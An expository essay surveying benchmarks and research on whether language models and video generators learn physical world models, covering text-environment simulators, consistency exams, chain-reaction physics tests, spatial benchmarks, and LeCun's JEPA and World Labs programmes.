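Models released after GPT-4 still failed some simple puzzles. In 2024 the news site Freethink described one in which a one-armed man puts a tomato, a potato and a carrot on a plate, turns the plate upside down several times, and counts the vegetables still on it. The answer is zero, because everything would have fallen off. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually answered one or two, perhaps because a tomato can be classed as a fruit. According to the article, future models would probably be trained on its exact wording, which would make the puzzle useless as a test.

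### Simulating text environments

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested language models as world models in the older sense, as predictors of an action's result. In a text environment, a program keeps track of a small world while a player types actions such as "open the fridge" and reads what happens. For most environments, the researchers collected tens of thousands of transcripts, mainly with GPT-4o as the player. They then trained two open base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the program's next reply. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real reply exactly.

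To see whether small errors add up, they had seven other language models carry out whole tasks inside the simulation, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The last column of the table shows the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the same models' success rate when they worked in the real environment from the start.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Success of replayed actions, relative to real |
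| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 48.9% | one action only |

The TextWorld accuracy is an underimate, because several wordings can describe the same result. Many of the SciWorld errors also seem to have been harmless. With 98.6% accuracy per step, a model would complete 30 steps without a mistake only about 66% of the time, yet actions chosen in the simulation worked 91% as often as actions chosen in the real environment.

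The simulation of WebShop diverged from the real shop because the model had to generate search results without access to the shop's catalogue. When the researchers supplied real search results at the start, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The model had therefore learned how the shop works but lacked information about its products.

More data and larger models helped only where there was more to learn. In the first three environments, which follow fixed rules, accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 transcripts, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did almost as well as larger ones. Accuracy in WebShop rose until about 70,000 transcripts, and in StableToolBench it was still rising at 160,000. Larger models also did better in both.

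Coverage mattered as much as quantity, as it did for the taxi networks. In one SciWorld experiment, training the simulator on 4,000 transcripts of GPT-4o gave a ratio of only 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Training it on 1,000 transcripts from each of four models raised the ratio to 0.81, even though GPT-4o-mini was not one of the four.

This is good evidence that predicting text can produce a working simulator, because the researchers started from base models and trained them further only on text. The simulator also worked in household layouts and types of room it had not seen in training. However, in ALFWorld and SciWorld it received a full description of the starting state, including details hidden from the player. These worlds also consist mostly of discrete facts, such as whether the cup is in the fridge, so success in them is little evidence of how well the simulator would handle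 distances, speeds or forces.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a panel from earlier in 2026 had got wrong, so the exam concentrates on models' weaknesses. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions.

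The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. People who answered one version from each group were right 90.8% of the time, so these models were more accurate than a typical person working alone. But the same five models averaged only 86% when they had to answer all four versions in a group correctly four times each.

A model that was right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would meet the standard of sixteen correct answers in a row only 72% of the time. The leading models did better because their errors are not independent. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and 97.5% correctly on all four of four tries, so it fails almost the same few questions every time.

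Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The nine best models met the consistency standard 83% to 97% of the time on groups of text-only questions, compared with 64% to 89% on groups with images. Longer reasoning also helped much less with images. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its consistency from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual tasks. The main weakness is therefore in reading the scene, and longer reasoning does little to correct a misreading.

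In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a riddle even though Kelly and colleagues had changed the key condition. A single well-known question, such as LeCun's, cannot reveal this kind of failure. The exam provides much less evidence about whether the model knows how objects behave, since only 16 questions are in its physical common sense category.

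### When a small difference decides the outcome

Current models do much worse when they have to work out a quantity. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested 30 models on pictures of chain reactions in which someone pushes a ball that sets off dominoes, seesaws or pendulums. The models had to predict which bystanders the chain reaction would kill. The pictures come in pairs that differ in one measurement, and a physics simulator confirms that this difference changes whether one person survives.

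In one pair of situations, a seesaw holds spikes above a person, and a ball drops into a bucket at one end of the seesaw. The ball tips the seesaw and brings the spikes down if the counterweight is 1.25 grid squares wide, but not if it is 1.5 squares wide. Claude Opus 5.5 described a plausible chain reaction but got both cases wrong.

A model that always gave the same answer for both pictures would be right about the deciding person half the time. Without help, the leading models were right about that person at most 75% of the time and predicted everyone's fate correctly in both pictures for at most 40% of pairs.

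Ferrara located the problem by adding help in stages. Pointing out the decisive step made little difference. Replacing the picture with exact coordinates raised the scores of the Claude 5.5 models by at most six percentage points, so misreading the picture explains few of these errors. The leading models could do the decisive calculation but usually failed to find it themselves. When Ferrara wrote it out with the numbers it needed, they were right about the deciding person 80% to 92% of the time.

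This partly supports LeCun, since models trained largely on text can identify what tends to cause what but often get the amounts wrong. Textbooks explain levers and falling balls in detail, though, so these errors don't show that text lacks the necessary knowledge. The models seem to have trouble applying it, like those that had learned Newton's law but did not use it on the orbit data. The test is also hard. Most people would probably struggle to judge the seesaw by eye, and Ferrara did not let the models write and run a simulation, which an AI agent could do in practice.

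*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reversed the task by asking models to infer causes from effects. A model receives pictures from inside an apparatus, such as a vehicle cabin containing balloons, balls and pendulums, and must work out what someone did to the apparatus from outside at each step. GPT-6.1 Sol identified all six steps in 68.0% of the longest sequences and GPT-6.1 Terra in 65.0%. No other model exceeded 28.5%, and the best open-weight model reached 12.5%.

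GPT-6.1 Sol was right 83.7% of the time when it had to identify only one step. If its errors were independent, it would get six steps right only 34% of the time, but it did so twice as often. It therefore seems to handle some of the situations well and others badly, rather than making occasional random mistakes.

### People and models on spatial tasks

How models compare with people on spatial reasoning depends heavily on the test. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has reached human performance on two-dimensional spatial reasoning. *FlowBench* (2026), which tests judgments of distance and position in a scene, finds that GPT-6 Astra is more accurate than people in every category on real scenes, but that people do better than the standard models on simulated ones.

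People do better than models on two other tests. *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) tests how well models predict what a spatial arrangement will look like, and *TuringSpace* (2026) tests them on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs.

| Test | Leading model | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *FlowBench*, relative positions in real scenes | 94% | 87% |
| *FlowBench*, judging whether objects are within a given distance | 86% | 71% |
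| *SpaceCast-Bench* | 58% | 87% |
| *TuringSpace*, solving all three versions of a puzzle | 58% | 85% |

The most relevant result for the question of world models comes from *TuringSpace*, where almost all the proprietary models did worst on puzzles that require following a scene as it changes over time. The strongest models had only a small lead on those puzzles. Another November 2026 benchmark, *TriPhysBench*, tests models on physical questions about events in videos. The best of its six models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged only 0.50 out of 1, but the six did not include the strongest models available by then.

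### Whether video generators learn physical laws

If language models struggle with physics because text leaves too much out, models trained on video should do better, since video shows motion directly. Most video generators learn by removing added noise from clips rather than by predicting tokens, but they also have to predict what happens next when they continue a scene.

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated balls that obeyed simple laws of motion. For speeds and sizes within the range of the training data, the motion was almost perfect. Outside that range the errors were much larger, and neither more data nor larger models fixed them. The networks seemed to imitate the most similar training video. When the training videos contained only slow and fast balls, a ball that started at medium speed tended to slow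 down or speed up to match the balls in those videos.

Scaling did help with new combinations of familiar objects. When Kang and colleagues increased the number of scene types in training from 6 to 60, the share of generated videos that people judged physically wrong fell from 67% to 10%. Like the orbit networks, the video generators could handle many situations without having learned a general law.

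In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, Motamed and colleagues (2025) filmed physical experiments and asked video generators to continue the films. A score of 100 means that a generated video matches the real one as closely as two recordings of the same event match each other. The best generator scored below 30. Sora's videos looked the most realistic, but it had one of the lowest scores.

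Generators have improved since then, but Ferrara wrote in November 2026 that they still produce physically wrong outcomes. Like Ferrara's pairs of pictures, newer tests such as *PhysResponse* (2026) use controlled interventions. For example, if a ball is dropped from twice the height in the starting image, it should take about 1.4 times as long to land. A generator that only imitates typical videos would probably get this wrong.

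### The programmes of AMI Labs and World Labs

LeCun draws a different lesson from the failures of video generators. He thinks video is the right data but predicting every pixel is the wrong task. In the 2022 interview, he explained that a language model can give a probability for every word in its vocabulary, but nobody can list all the ways a video might continue. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview in the journal *Dædalus*, he says he was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text. The Chinese commentator 歪睿老哥 (2026) explains in *世界模型不是更大的多模态大模型* that if a person in a video might step left or right, a model that minimises pixel error tends to average the two futures into a blur.

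LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network summarises a whole video clip as a list of numbers, and a second summarises a copy with parts hidden. A third network is trained to predict the first summary from the second. The summaries can leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree, and keep what matters for prediction, such as the path of a ball.

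*Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta in 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. The best-known evidence for his approach comes from V-JEPA 2, which his colleagues at Meta released that year. They trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of robot recordings that showed how actions change a scene. A robot arm could then use the model to plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. The model's prediction error also rises sharply when a video shows something impossible, such as a ball vanishing in mid-air. This is a sign of physical knowledge, although detecting that a ball has vanished is much easier than predicting where it will land.

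Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded World Labs, distinguishes three kinds of world model. Renderers produce convincing images, simulators reproduce the physical structure of a world accurately enough to train robots in it, and planners predict what a robot should do. World Labs' first product, Marble, turns text, pictures or video into three-dimensional scenes that users can move around in. A scene that looks right from every angle shows that the model has learned a lot of geometry, but not that it has learned how objects would move if someone pushed them.

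The most convincing evidence for LeCun's approach would be a JEPA model that beat a multimodal language model of similar cost on physical tasks that neither was trained on, such as handling objects in an unfamiliar kitchen. Li's approach would gain similar support if robots trained in generated scenes worked well in real rooms with little further training. Both approaches would look weaker if ordinary multimodal language models succeeded at these tasks first, or if models trained on video kept failing outside the range of their training data, as Kang and colleagues' generators did.

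LeCun's claim about the limits of text needs a separate test, because JEPA models could be the best way to control robots even if language models learn a great deal of physics from text.

### Which part of the training deserves the credit?

Developers trained most of the models in these benchmarks on images as well as text, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The models' successes and failures therefore don't show what next-token prediction on text alone can or can't do. For example, when a model miscounts the mugs in a picture, the error may come from how it processes images rather than from a lack of knowledge about mugs.

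Models do much better when they reason in writing before answering, a skill that reinforcement learning develops. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 3.6 Flash met the consistency standard 8.0% of the time without reasoning first and 44.7% of the time at high effort. Pretraining may still have supplied most of the knowledge the model used in its reasoning, and Zhu suggests that training through interaction can strengthen an implicit world model that prediction has already produced.

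Researchers could fairly test LeCun's claim that text leaves out something important by training two models of the same size on the same text and adding video to the training of only one. They could then ask both models the same physical questions in words. If the model trained with video did much better, LeCun would be right. Ferrara gave a single trained model the same problem in pictures and in words, which doesn't test this claim because the model had already learned from both.

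Comparisons of model size give mixed results. In *Sophon* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, increasing the size of Qwen-VL from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised its score only from 51.1% to 54.7%, while three leading proprietary models scored around 80%. The larger Qwen-VL ran in a compressed form, which may have slightly lowered its score. *TriPhysBench* finds that larger models generally do better. In *DominoBench*, most larger open-weight models could use the decisive calculation when Ferrara supplied it, but those with up to 16 billion parameters mostly stayed near chance on the pictures even with it.

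Training on the right kind of task can matter more than size. After training in the *TuringSpace* environment, a model with 9 billion parameters beat open-weight models more than 250 times as large. In *CaveBench*, Claude Sonnet 5 identified all six steps 3.0% of the time, and its successor, Sonnet 5.5, did so 16.5% of the time. That gain could have come from better pretraining, more images or more reinforcement learning, and we can't tell which from the scores.

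Base models would provide a cleaner test of pretraining. A company that has published a loss curve could give each base model on the curve a written version of Ferrara's pairs and compare the probabilities of "dies" and "survives" in the two cases of each pair. If these probabilities moved further in the right direction as the loss fell, that would be direct evidence that better text prediction brings better physical prediction.
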